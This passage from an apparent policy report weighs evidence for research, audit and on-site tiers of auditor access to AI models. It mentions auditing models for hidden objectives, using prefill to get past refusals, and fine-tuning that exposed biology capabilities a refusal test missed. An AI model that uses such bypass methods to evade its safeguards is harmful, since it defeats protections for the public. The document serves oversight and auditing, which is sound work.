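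The research tier has the most direct evidence to support it. AuditBench and the censorship study both found that text outside the assistant's turn can help auditors, though the gains were uneven and ordinary conversations sometimes worked just as well. Leaving the classifiers on is a judgement call, because none of these studies tested whether they interfere with audits. They should rarely do so, since an auditor looking for favouritism or a hidden objective seldom needs instructions for a weapon.

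The protections for the audit tier come mostly from other industries. Financial auditors work under confidentiality rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. These precedents show that auditors can handle sensitive material, but an AI auditor with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests also has a tool that could be used to cause harm. The figure of twenty business days for an audit is a regulatory standard, and no experiment has established how long an audit needs.

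The sampling experiments give little support to the on-site tier, since tools that read internal states did worse than well-designed text inputs. Fine-tuning has better support because, in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it revealed biology abilities that a refusal test would have missed. An auditor who could only prefill the model might have got past the refusals, but would not have measured what further training could add.
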